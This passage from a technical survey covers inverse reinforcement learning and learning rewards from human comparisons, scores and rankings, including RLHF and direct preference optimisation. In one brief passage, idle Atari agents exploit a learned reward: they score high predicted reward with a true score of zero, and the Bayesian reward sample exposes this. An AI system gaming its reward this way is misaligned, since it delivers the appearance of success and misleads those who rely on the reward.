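If the current reward is on a leaf far from the expert's path, the restarted learner will probably miss it. This does no harm, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert, who earns nothing under this reward either. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise points out that standard methods require the learner to do as well as every possible policy, although doing as well as policies that visit similar states to the expert's would be enough.

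The general guarantee is weaker than the example suggests, because it allows for random outcomes and many possible policies. With A actions, each stage of the backward method needs at most on the order of

T³A²/ε² · ln(|Π||F|/δ)

steps, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of possible policies and rewards, ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. For the 50-step tree with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the 50 stages together come to about 1.8 × 10¹¹ steps, leaving out constants. For the 20-step tree the total is about 2 × 10⁹, which is more than the number of leaves. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only for longer episodes.

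### Compounding errors and access to a simulator

Restarts can make the final policy less reliable, because the learner practises from states that the expert reached but has to reach them by itself at test time. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the policy has a 10% chance of falling off a cliff at the first step, which adds a loss of 1 for every remaining step. The expected loss is about 10. During training, only one restart in 100 begins at the first step, so the average error per step is 0.001. The expected loss is about 100² times this error. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a given training error, the loss can grow with the square of the horizon, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning it grows only in proportion to the horizon.

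Fitting a classifier to the expert's actions has the same quadratic bound and requires no interaction. The restarted learner still has an advantage because it observes the consequences of its mistakes. If a later part of its policy sometimes drifts towards a cliff, the learner can learn to keep further away beforehand, whereas the classifier would copy the expert's exact position.

Swamy and colleagues also propose a compromise that starts some episodes from the expert's states and the others from the normal starting state. They tested it on simulated walking robots and two mazes, with 25 demonstrations for each walking task. The method learned faster than a strong adversarial method in four of five environments. An even mixture worked best for walking, where the robot has to get up to speed before it can copy the expert's gait. Starting every episode from the expert's states worked best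 in the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way.

The method works only if the user can put the environment into any recorded state. Most simulators allow this, but a real robot cannot begin an episode in mid-stride. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids this requirement by adding the expert's transitions to the learner's replay buffer, the stored experience it learns from. The learner can then train on valuable states before it can reach them. In *The Virtues of Pessimism*, a learner with such a buffer reached 90% of the expert's performance on four simulated robots after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps, significantly faster than without it. Neither approach reduces the number of reward steps.

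### Planning carefully for only a few steps

Road networks have simple dynamics, because each turn leads to a known road segment, but they are very large. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fits a reward to 110 million recorded trips on a network of 200 million road segments. As with the Pittsburgh taxis, each destination defines a separate forward problem.

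The maximum-entropy method starts its backward pass with information only at the destination. The information spreads by one segment per sweep, so covering the whole map takes at least as many sweeps as there are segments between the destination and the segment farthest from it. The Google team instead starts each segment with the reward of its best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm computes quickly. This made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

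Their main method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, then runs only H sweeps. The resulting policy chooses randomly among routes for H steps, with better routes more likely, and follows the single best route from there to the destination. At H = 0 the method becomes Maximum Margin Planning. At H = 1 it gives the softened policy that Neu and Szepesvári used, and with unlimited H it is the maximum-entropy method. (This H is a planning horizon and can be much shorter than the trip.)

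In the earlier example of three equally good routes, H = 1 gives the separate route a probability of one half, because the policy compares only the best route in each direction. If the shared road splits at the next junction, H = 2 counts both branches and gives each route a probability of one third. Routes that split beyond the horizon still count as one.

The team compared horizons of 2, 10 and 100 in nine cities. H = 10 performed best and also trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. The table gives the percentage of car trips where the predicted route exactly matched the driver's.

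| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus one parameter per segment connection |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Margin Planning, H = 0 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Softened policy, H = 1 | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Receding horizon, best H | 45.5 | 50.3 |
| Maximum entropy, unlimited H | 45.2 | 50.1 |

Truncation mainly saved time. Its gain of 0.2 percentage points over maximum entropy was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051), whereas the richer reward added almost 5 points. Part of that larger gain came from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that road. Such a parameter improves the routes but doesn't reflect what drivers generally prefer.

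A finite horizon also avoids a failure of the maximum-entropy model. Suppose every junction has three exits and every segment has a reward of −c. Each additional step triples the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by e⁻ᶜ, so the sum over all paths is finite only if c is greater than ln 3, or about 1.10. Otherwise, endless detours dominate the sum and the loss becomes infinite. The team observed large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully to manage them.

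The team also merged each map segment that has only one exit with the segment it leads to, and split the busiest junctions. These changes made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no change in accuracy. The merging is exact for linear rewards but only approximate for neural networks. The team also divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each.

The final model had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 V100 GPU-years to train. It exactly matched 49.6% of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a method based on travel times and hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters the gain was 24%, but only in the test cities.

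*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, still lists having to solve a separate problem for each destination as a main limitation of models that choose one road at a time. The review suggests compressing the network, starting each solution from an earlier one, and learning value estimates that several destinations can share. It also advises keeping an exact or certified value calculation, because an approximate policy that predicts most turns correctly may never reach the destination, or may choose implausible detours when a road closes. There is limited evidence that learned route preferences carry over to other networks, and in the Google study each region's model did worse outside its own region.

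## Comparisons and scores supplied by people

The methods so far learn from what an expert did, and they use much of their computation to work out what other policies would do. An algorithm can also learn from a person who watches two recorded drives and judges which was better. It can fit a reward to these judgments without solving a forward problem, because it only has to add up the reward along each recording. Neither drive has to be good, and the person does not need to know how to drive.

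Answering such a preference query takes a person's time, whereas the policy comparisons in Abbeel and Ng's loop take only computation.

### From answers to a reward

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such answers in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

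If two paths have equal total reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward path to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. This is the maximum-entropy model with only two paths, so its normaliser has two terms and no longer requires two passes over all the states.

Suppose the reward is linear, and let d be the feature totals of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. The log-likelihood of the answer is ln σ(w·d). The derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the gradient is

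(1 − p)d, where p = σ(w·d).

The less likely an answer is under the current weights, the more it changes them, from almost nothing to almost the full difference d. Summing these updates over all answers amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, which is also how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it. The log-likelihood is concave for a linear reward, so every local maximum is a global one. With 64 features, each answer adds about 130 multiplications to a gradient step.

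The nine-cell grid has a pair simple enough to fit by hand. Watching the agent walk through the centre to the corner left the centre's reward c anywhere between 0 and 1.9, with the corner's reward at 1. Now suppose 100 people compare that walk with the walk round the edge, and 60 prefer the one through the centre. The two walks differ only in the centre feature, by 0.81, so p = σ(0.81c) and the average gradient is

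0.81 × (0.6 − σ(0.81c)).

The likelihood is highest when 0.81c = ln(60/40) = 0.405, which gives c = 0.5. The size of c here depends on how much people disagree. If all 100 had preferred the centre walk, the likelihood would keep rising as c grew, and the fit would need a bound or a penalty on large weights.

The estimate is still rough. Each answer provides p(1 − p) × 0.81² = 0.157 units of statistical information about c, so the standard error after N answers is 1/√(0.157N), or 0.25 after 100 answers and 0.025 after 10,000.

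This pair also gives no information about the corner, because both walks reach it at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states more generally that comparisons can identify only the parts of a reward that affect differences. Adding the same constant to both totals does not change any answer.

### How many questions

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n trajectories, or 4,950 for 100 trajectories, but people can rank the trajectories without comparing every pair. A sorting algorithm inserts each new trajectory into an ordered list by asking people to compare it with the middle one, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If every answer is correct, this takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or 664 for 100 trajectories.

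In *Learning Cost Functions For Motion Planning From Human Preferences*, Gritsenko and Berenson used merge sort to rank 32 trajectories of a simulated robot taking a wheel off a car. A person compared videos of the trajectories in pairs, and merge sort needs at most 129 of the 496 possible comparisons. The researchers then trained a decision tree to predict which of four quality classes a trajectory belonged to. It classified 91% of the training trajectories correctly, but only 69% of the held-out ones. Sorting saved human time, but 32 trajectories were probably too few to learn from.

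People also make mistakes. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove how many comparisons an exact ranking takes when each answer is wrong with probability q. For long lists, the noiseless number is multiplied by

1/I(q) + 1/((1 − 2q) log₂((1 − q)/q)),

where I(q) = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the information in one answer, measured in bits. The first term covers finding the order and the second covers making sure of neighbouring trajectories. The table applies the formula to 100 trajectories, at half a minute per answer.

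| Ranking 100 trajectories | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair once | 4,950 | 41 hours |
| Sorting, no errors | 664 | 5.5 hours |
| Sorting, 10% errors | about 1,500 | 13 hours |
| Sorting, 30% errors | about 7,000 | 58 hours |

When 30% of answers are wrong, sorting takes more answers than there are pairs, so some pairs must be compared more than once. The theorem assumes that errors in repeated answers are independent. A person asked the same question twice will often make the same mistake both times, so the repeats should go to different people. If each pair can be compared only once, no algorithm can reliably find the exact order of a long list.

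Learning a reward with few parameters can take far fewer questions, because it allows fewer rankings. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a person who ranks n objects with known positions in d dimensions by distance from an unknown ideal point. Linear rewards are a special case. The number of possible rankings grows like n²ᵈ instead of n!, so finding the right one takes at least about 2d log₂ n questions, or 27 for 100 trajectories and two features. Their algorithm needs a constant multiple of d log n questions on average, although some arrangements can require n − 1.

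This works only if the algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers. With two features, comparing a random half of all pairs determines the ranking with a probability of at most about 25%. However, the ranking may not need to be exact, since a reward that puts a few near-ties in the wrong order could still lead to a good policy.

Many comparisons provide little information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person prefers the first drive, and to the squared difference in the drives' features. If one drive is clearly better and p is 0.99, the answer carries 4% as much information as one with the same feature difference and p = 0.5. Answers about two nearly identical drives also carry little information, because the person is guessing about a tiny difference. The most informative comparisons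 are between drives that differ a lot in their features but are almost equally good.

The comparisons must also connect the different groups of items. If people compare city drives only with city drives and motorway drives only with motorway drives, and the two groups share no features, no number of answers will show which group is better. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) identifies this connectivity and the margin between the compared items as the factors that govern learning from a limited number of comparisons.

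### Rewards from ranked demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone, a poor expert usually leads to a poor policy, because the algorithm looks for a reward that makes the expert seem nearly optimal. Ranking the demonstrations can avoid this. If a person ranks three slow drivers and places the faster ones higher, a reward that increases with speed explains the ranking, and an agent that optimises this reward can drive faster than all three.

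*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method built on this idea. T-REX fits a neural network that assigns a reward to each observation, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the ranking. The demonstrations don't need to include actions. After the reward is fixed, a single run of ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy.

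The T-REX paper tests the method on eight Atari video games with 12 demonstrations per game, which give 66 pairs. This is very little data for a neural network, so for most games the reward was trained on 6,000 pairs of short clips cut from the demonstrations. Each clip took the rank of the demonstration it came from, and the clip from the better demonstration never started earlier in the game than the other. Some of these labels are wrong, since a clip from a worse demonstration can show better play, but no person has to supply them. Training the reward took 30,000 gradient steps, and training the policy took 50 million frames of play. The paper gives no running times.

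The learned policies beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout and 32,346 against 800 in Q*bert. In Hero, which requires finding a way through a maze, the policy scored 0 while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, which suggests that it was based on something that merely accompanied better play in the demonstrations.

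These results used rankings by the true game score. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the videos, collecting six answers for each of 66 pairs per game, or 396 answers. Counting only the pairs therefore understates the human work by a factor of at least six. After pairs without a clear majority were dropped, 54 to 59 remained per game. The majority answers agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of these pairs, depending on the game, and the policies beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs.

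Sometimes a ranking is available without asking anyone. Brown and colleagues ranked recordings of a learning robot by when they were made, assuming that later attempts were better, and most of the results were comparable to those with true rankings.

### Many possible rewards instead of one

T-REX returns a single reward, although many others may fit 66 comparisons nearly as well. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead draws a sample of plausible rewards. It repeatedly proposes a small change to the current reward and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new reward fits the data. If the data are demonstrations, evaluating each proposal requires solving a forward problem.

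Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, replaced the demonstrations' likelihood with the Bradley-Terry likelihood of a ranking. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network that summarises each game observation in 64 features, then freezes it and varies only the weights on those features. The feature totals of the 12 demonstrations never change, so the algorithm computes them once. The main work for each proposed set of weights is then 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. For 100,000 proposals that is 7.7 × 10⁷, less than a third of one forward solution on the 128 × 128 grid.

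Sampling 100,000 reward functions using 66 comparisons took about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor to sample one. The five minutes do not include training the features beforehand or training the policy afterwards, which still takes a full reinforcement learning run.

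The sample of rewards can expose a reward that an agent could exploit. In the game Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out. Its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained agents, but its true score was 0. Under the least favourable 5% of the sampled rewards, the idle agent got −1,557 or less, while the trained agent got 31.5 or less. In Breakout, another idle agent had an average predicted reward of 41.2, which fell to −5.0 after the researchers added two more ranked recordings, including one of this agent.

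Rankings are less useful when all the demonstrations are good. On small grids, with more than five optimal demonstrations, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX learns from rankings, and because the demonstrations were all optimal, it could only rank them above random behaviour.

### Choosing the next question

The two extra recordings in Breakout helped because they addressed a specific weakness of the reward. Active query methods automatically search for questions that address such weaknesses.

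Suppose the only unknown is c, which lies between 0 and 1.9, and a person's answer about each available pair shows without error whether c is above or below some threshold. Asking about the middle of the remaining interval halves it, so ten questions narrow it to about 0.002. Ten questions with random thresholds would leave an interval of about 0.3 on average, and narrowing it to 0.002 would take about 2,000 questions. The advantage is smaller when answers are noisy, because choosing the middle leads to questions near the true value of c, which people answer least consistently.

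When the reward has more unknowns, each answer rules out some of the possible rewards. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm goes through pairs of trajectories in random order and requests a comparison only if earlier answers don't already determine the result. For a fixed number of features d, its total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of trajectories n. They also give a version that tolerates persistent errors and finds an approximately correct ranking with on the order of d log² n questions.

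Another approach is to ask the person to compare the two trajectories on which a sample of plausible rewards disagrees most. For 100 trajectories, 64 features and 1,000 sampled rewards, computing each trajectory's total under every reward takes 6.4 million multiplications, and checking all 4,950 pairs takes another five million simple operations. A computer does this in well under a second, while the person needs half a minute to answer. Resampling the rewards after each answer takes longer, so it can make sense to ask several questions before resampling.

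Choosing a pair to compare takes a lot of computation when the ideal pair is not among the recordings. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) proves that finding a policy with a given set of feature expectations is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists tractable query selection as an open challenge. Its method explores with ordinary reinforcement learning to collect better questions, which reintroduces the forward problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a statistical result, a bound on the number of answers that depends on the particular problem instead of the worst case.

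### Scores instead of comparisons

A person could also give each trajectory a score. Burchfiel and colleagues assume that the score is the trajectory's total reward plus some error. If each row of a matrix M holds the feature totals of one trajectory and v holds the scores, the weights solve

minimise ‖Mw − v‖.

Fitting a reward function to people's scores of trajectories is a single linear regression. It needs as many independent trajectories as there are features, unless the user adds a penalty that favours sparse weights. For 100 trajectories and 64 features, it takes about half a million multiplications and 100 human judgements.

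In the nine-cell grid, exact scores for two walks are enough to find the rewards of the corner and the centre. If the edge walk scores 6.561 and the centre walk 6.966, the corner is worth 1 and the centre (6.966 − 6.561)/0.81 = 0.5. It took 100 comparisons to get the same estimate with a standard error of 0.25. But if the judge rounds to whole numbers, both walks score 7, and the regression gives the centre a reward of 0.

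Burchfiel and colleagues bound the loss that scoring errors can cause. If every score is within δ of its true value and the regression fits every score to within ε, the policy that is best under the learned reward falls short of the truly optimal policy by at most 2(δ + ε). Rounding to whole points gives δ = 0.5, so the loss is at most 1 + 2ε. The bound holds only if mixtures of the scored trajectories can match the feature expectations of both policies, which they usually can't if either policy is much better than every scored trajectory.

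The researchers tested the method on a satellite image divided into 1,350 cells, with five terrain features and trajectories from random walks. A program supplied the scores. With errors of up to 100% in each score, nine trajectories were enough to find a policy with almost 80% of the best possible value. When the program rounded its scores to only five levels, 30 trajectories gave over 80%. With about 63,000 features and exact scores, 30 trajectories gave over 88%. These percentages are inflated because the researchers shifted all rewards to be non-negative before calculating the percentages, so even aimless movement earns some reward.

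The errors in these tests were also independent across scores, so they tended to average out, but people's errors often don't. One judge might give most drives between 6 and 9 while another uses the whole range from 1 to 10, and a judge may become stricter over an afternoon. If the strict judge happens to see mostly city drives, the regression will underestimate the reward for city driving. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person sees both trajectories, so any general strictness cancels out. An analyst can also fit a separate offset for each judge, but this requires enough scores from each one.

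Coarser labels can produce many comparisons without anyone having to compare pairs. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) divides hospital patients' records into good and bad outcomes and fits a linear reward so that every good record scores above every bad one. Fifty records of each kind would give 2,500 pairs from 100 labels, but the labels don't show which of two good records is better.

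### Language models

Developers of language models use the same likelihood on a larger scale. People see two responses to a prompt and choose one. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training raises this number for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model this way, and one pass through the data worked best.

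Fitting the reward again requires no forward problem, but using it does. In the standard method, a language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the new model π close to the original π₀. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and KL a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set out in different notation, the solution is known:

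π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids it by solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the probability of the person's choice of y⁺ over y⁻ is

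σ(β ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))).

Training adjusts π to make the recorded choices more likely. The probability of a recorded choice starts at 0.5 because π and π₀ start out the same. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the probability of the choice rises to σ(0.1 × ln 4) = 0.535 when β = 0.1. Training uses only the probabilities of the recorded responses under π and π₀, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning run. As in *IQ-Learn*, the policy contains an implied reward.

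In its basic form, the method uses no feedback on the responses that the improved model would produce. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tried several ways of updating a language model on new choices without a reward model. The best did somewhat better than a standard run with a fixed set of choices, but fell well short of their method with a reward model.

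### Recent counts of comparisons

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) includes a bound on the total squared error in the fitted reward differences that grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rewards. For a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the logarithmic term is about 17. Ignoring constants, reaching an average squared error of 0.01 then takes on the order of 1,700 comparisons. The bound applies to the pairs in the data and does not guarantee accuracy on very different ones.

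The choice of data matters as much as the amount. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on almost all the popular public preference datasets, separately and combined, and none did as well as a model trained on its own curated mixture. *RightDiff* (2026) collects about 109,000 comparisons but uses only 5,000 in its reinforcement learning stage, all borderline cases that its initial reward model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. People had already labelled or checked much of this data, so the selection saves computation rather than human time.

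Aouad and colleagues measured how much responses improve as the number of comparisons, M, grows. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used the models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The gain in true reward grew roughly with √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only 40%. The pattern persisted when noise changed 34% of the labels, although the fit was looser. For the smallest models, it was unclear from the data whether the gain followed √(log M) or log M, but returns diminish rapidly in either case.

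On one account, learning from comparisons resembles picking the largest of many random draws. The expected maximum of M draws from a normal distribution grows like √(2 ln M), so each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the number of draws.

Asghari and colleagues' algorithm needs far fewer comparisons. It updates the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, and it keeps several reward estimates and uses their uncertainty to choose which responses to ask people to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard run with 200,000. They also project that a million comparisons would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

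Using fewer choices does not seem to require generating more text. The basic version of the algorithm generates 32 responses per choice, or 640,000 for 20,000 choices. The standard run generates two responses per choice to collect the data and two more per prompt to train the policy, or 800,000 for 200,000 choices.

The two results are compatible because Aouad and colleagues' theorem assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, without any information about the rewards. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm compares better responses as the model improves, so its later questions depend on the earlier answers. In both studies, large reward models supplied the answers instead of human annotators. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, these models used the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumed. People are unlikely to follow this formula so closely, so the tenfold saving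 may be smaller with human annotators.

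## How many samples are needed

Most inverse methods learn from demonstrations rather than comparisons between behaviours. The number of demonstrations they need depends on the goal. In the nine-cell grid, a learner that only has to do as well as the expert can walk to the corner. To recover a usable reward, it must find a value between 0 and 1.9 for the centre's reward c. To recover everything the behaviour implies, it must find both ends of that interval and the limits on every other cell's reward. This last goal takes far more data than the other two, and demonstrations alone cannot supply it.

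### Performing as well as the expert

The loop compares computed policies with the expert using the expert's feature expectations, which it estimates by averaging over m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng use Hoeffding's inequality to work out how large m must be. Under this inequality, the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−2τ²m).

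Multiplying each feature total by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. With k features, the probability that at least one average is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, or 2k exp(−2τ²m). This step is the union bound. The sum is at most δ if

m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²).

Suppose the learner may fall short of the expert by ε. Abbeel and Ng allow half of this for errors in the data and half for the loop, which therefore stops at a distance of ε/2. If each of k averages is off by at most τ, the whole list is off by a distance of at most τ√k. In the rescaled units this must not exceed (1−γ)ε/2, so τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k), and

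m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

For k = 64, (1−γ)ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each average must be within 0.00625 of its true value, which takes about 100,000 expert trajectories. The number of states does not appear in the formula.

A different last step in the derivation gives a much smaller m for the same algorithm and guarantee. The absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so if every average is within τ of its true value, the estimate of the expert's value is also within τ in the rescaled units. Setting τ = 0.05 is then enough, which reduces m by a factor of 64, to about 1,570.

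In their 2004 experiment on a 128 × 128 grid, Abbeel and Ng found that the inverse method needed only a few trajectories to approach the expert's performance. A simpler method, which copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more because it had to observe most of the 16,384 cells. Two others used a single rule for each of the 64 regions, which is too crude to match the expert with any amount of data. The test favoured the inverse method because the algorithm knew the transition probabilities and because its score was that of the best policy it produced under the true reward, which a user could not compute.

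With the driving experiment's 15 features, the same accuracy and confidence would require about 19,000 recordings, but Abbeel and Ng used only one per driving style. They had no true reward for measuring the loss, so the result shows only that the learned driving looked right.

If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens gradually. A discrepancy of up to 0.01 per step changes the value of any policy by at most 1 when γ = 0.99, so the difference in value between two policies changes by at most 2.

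### Copying the expert with a classifier

A classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state needs no reward, features or forward solutions. In 2010, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, proved how much value such a classifier can lose. They consider episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a classifier that disagrees with the expert's action at most a fraction ε of the time at each step. For any expert, the loss is at most

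2√ε · H².

The square root comes from experts who act at random. The proof divides the states by whether the expert takes the classifier's action with a probability of at least 1 − ε₁. Where it does, always following the classifier loses at most ε₁H². The other states make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of those the expert visits, and lose at most (ε/ε₁)H². The sum of these two bounds is smallest when ε₁ = √ε.

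If the expert is optimal, the loss is at most 4εH³. An optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions, so a classifier that always picks one of them does no worse. If the expert falls short of optimal by Δ, the bound is 4εH³ + Δ. A lemma in the same paper gives a bound of εH² for an expert who never randomises.

| Expert | Largest possible loss | Error rate that guarantees a loss of at most 10 when H = 100 |
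|---|---|---|
| Any | 2√ε · H² | 0.00000025 |
| Optimal | 4εH³ | 0.0000025 |
| Deterministic | εH² | 0.001 |

The bounds on the loss for an arbitrary expert and for an optimal one both equal H, the largest possible total reward, when the classifier's error rate ε is 1/(4H²). Below that error rate, the bound for an optimal expert is smaller. Syed and Schapire conclude that good experts are easier to imitate. If the error rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, halving the bound takes twice as many recordings of an optimal expert but four times as many of an arbitrary one.

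The number of recordings also depends on how many policies the classifier has to choose from. By a standard result, choosing among N deterministic policies that include the expert's takes at most (ln N + ln(H/δ))/ε recordings. On the 128 × 128 grid with four actions, ln N is 22,713, so the bound is about 23 million recordings for an error rate ε of 0.001. The inverse method needs about 1,570 recordings for a similar loss because it has only 64 features to learn about, but it also needs the transition probabilities and must solve a forward problem in every round.

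### Recovering one usable reward

A user who wants to train a new agent needs a reward under which the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Finding such a reward is harder when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, because a reward that meets this condition under the estimates may not meet it under the true probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) study this problem in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an expert whose action in every state is known.

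They require the problem to be β-strict separable. This means that for some reward R whose absolute values sum to 1,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ β > 0

in every state and for every action a that the expert does not take. It is Ng and Russell's condition for optimality with a margin of β.

In the two-state example, where the agent stays or switches, the left-hand side is R₂ − R₁ in both states. Its largest value is 1, so the problem is separable for any β up to 1. Suppose instead that the actions are unreliable, and that from either state the expert's action leads to state 2 with probability 0.51 and the alternative with probability 0.50. The largest margin is then 0.01. About 20,000 trials of each action are needed for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors. If the observed frequencies were 0.49 for the expert's action and 0.50 for the alternative, the learner would infer that the expert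 prefers state 1.

Komanduru and Honorio prove that with n states, some problems require on the order of n log n observed trajectories. They construct a large family of problems with two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the alternative differs slightly from one problem to the next. Each problem has a reward that works for it and for no other problem in the family, so a learner that finds a working reward has also identified the problem. By Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, the number of observations needed to identify one of M possibilities is at least about log M divided by the information in each observation. To make M large, they place points on a high-dimensional sphere so that no two are too close together, and derive the problems from the gaps between them.

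In 2019 the same two researchers proved an upper bound of order n² log(nk) for k actions. For the 128 × 128 grid, the lower bound comes to about 160,000 and the upper bound to about 3 billion, ignoring constants and the effect of β. The true requirement could be anywhere between them. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also note that the lower bound is for picking a reward from a finite set, so it does not measure how accurately a learner knows all the rewards that fit.

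### Estimating the feasible reward set

Metelli and colleagues take the whole feasible reward set as the target, which leaves the choice of a reward until later. They consider episodes of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1 that may depend on the state, the action and the step h. Every feasible reward then has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state and step that is zero after the last step. The penalty A is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The first two terms are potential shaping without discounting. A learner therefore knows the whole set once it knows the transition probabilities and which actions the expert takes, and it never has to list the rewards.

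They measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimated one. The sets are within ε of each other if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most ε in every entry. In the nine-cell grid, suppose the true range for c is 0 to 1.9. An estimated range of 0 to 1.7 is at a distance of 0.2 from it. Although c = 1 is feasible, an estimate containing only that value is at a distance of 1, because the true range extends down to c = 0.

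The samples in this analysis come from a simulator. The learner chooses a state, an action and a step, and receives the next state and the action the expert would take in the chosen state. Demonstrations cannot replace these samples, because they never show what happens after actions the expert avoids. The main theorems assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so their sample counts include only transitions.

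For S states and A actions, the number of transitions that any method needs in the worst case is at least of order

H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S).

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³, since the learner can pool samples from different steps.

A simple method achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. In each pass, it draws one next state for every combination of state, action and step, updates the estimated probabilities, and computes how far off they could still be. It stops when the resulting error in the rewards is at most ε everywhere. The method doesn't solve any forward problems or update a candidate reward.

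On the 128 × 128 grid with H = 100, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the same dynamics at every step, the lower bound is 4.2 × 10¹¹ transitions and the upper bound for uniform sampling is 9 × 10¹⁶. The two formulas depend on H, S, A and ε in the same way, and the factor of about 200,000 between them comes from constants and a logarithm. An error of ε in the rewards can cause an error of order Hε in the values, about 10 here, which is similar to the loss allowed in the earlier calculations.

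### Where the extra factor of S comes from

Learning to act well for one known reward takes a number of simulated transitions proportional to S. But the bound for the feasible set grows with S², because the set contains a reward for every possible value function V.

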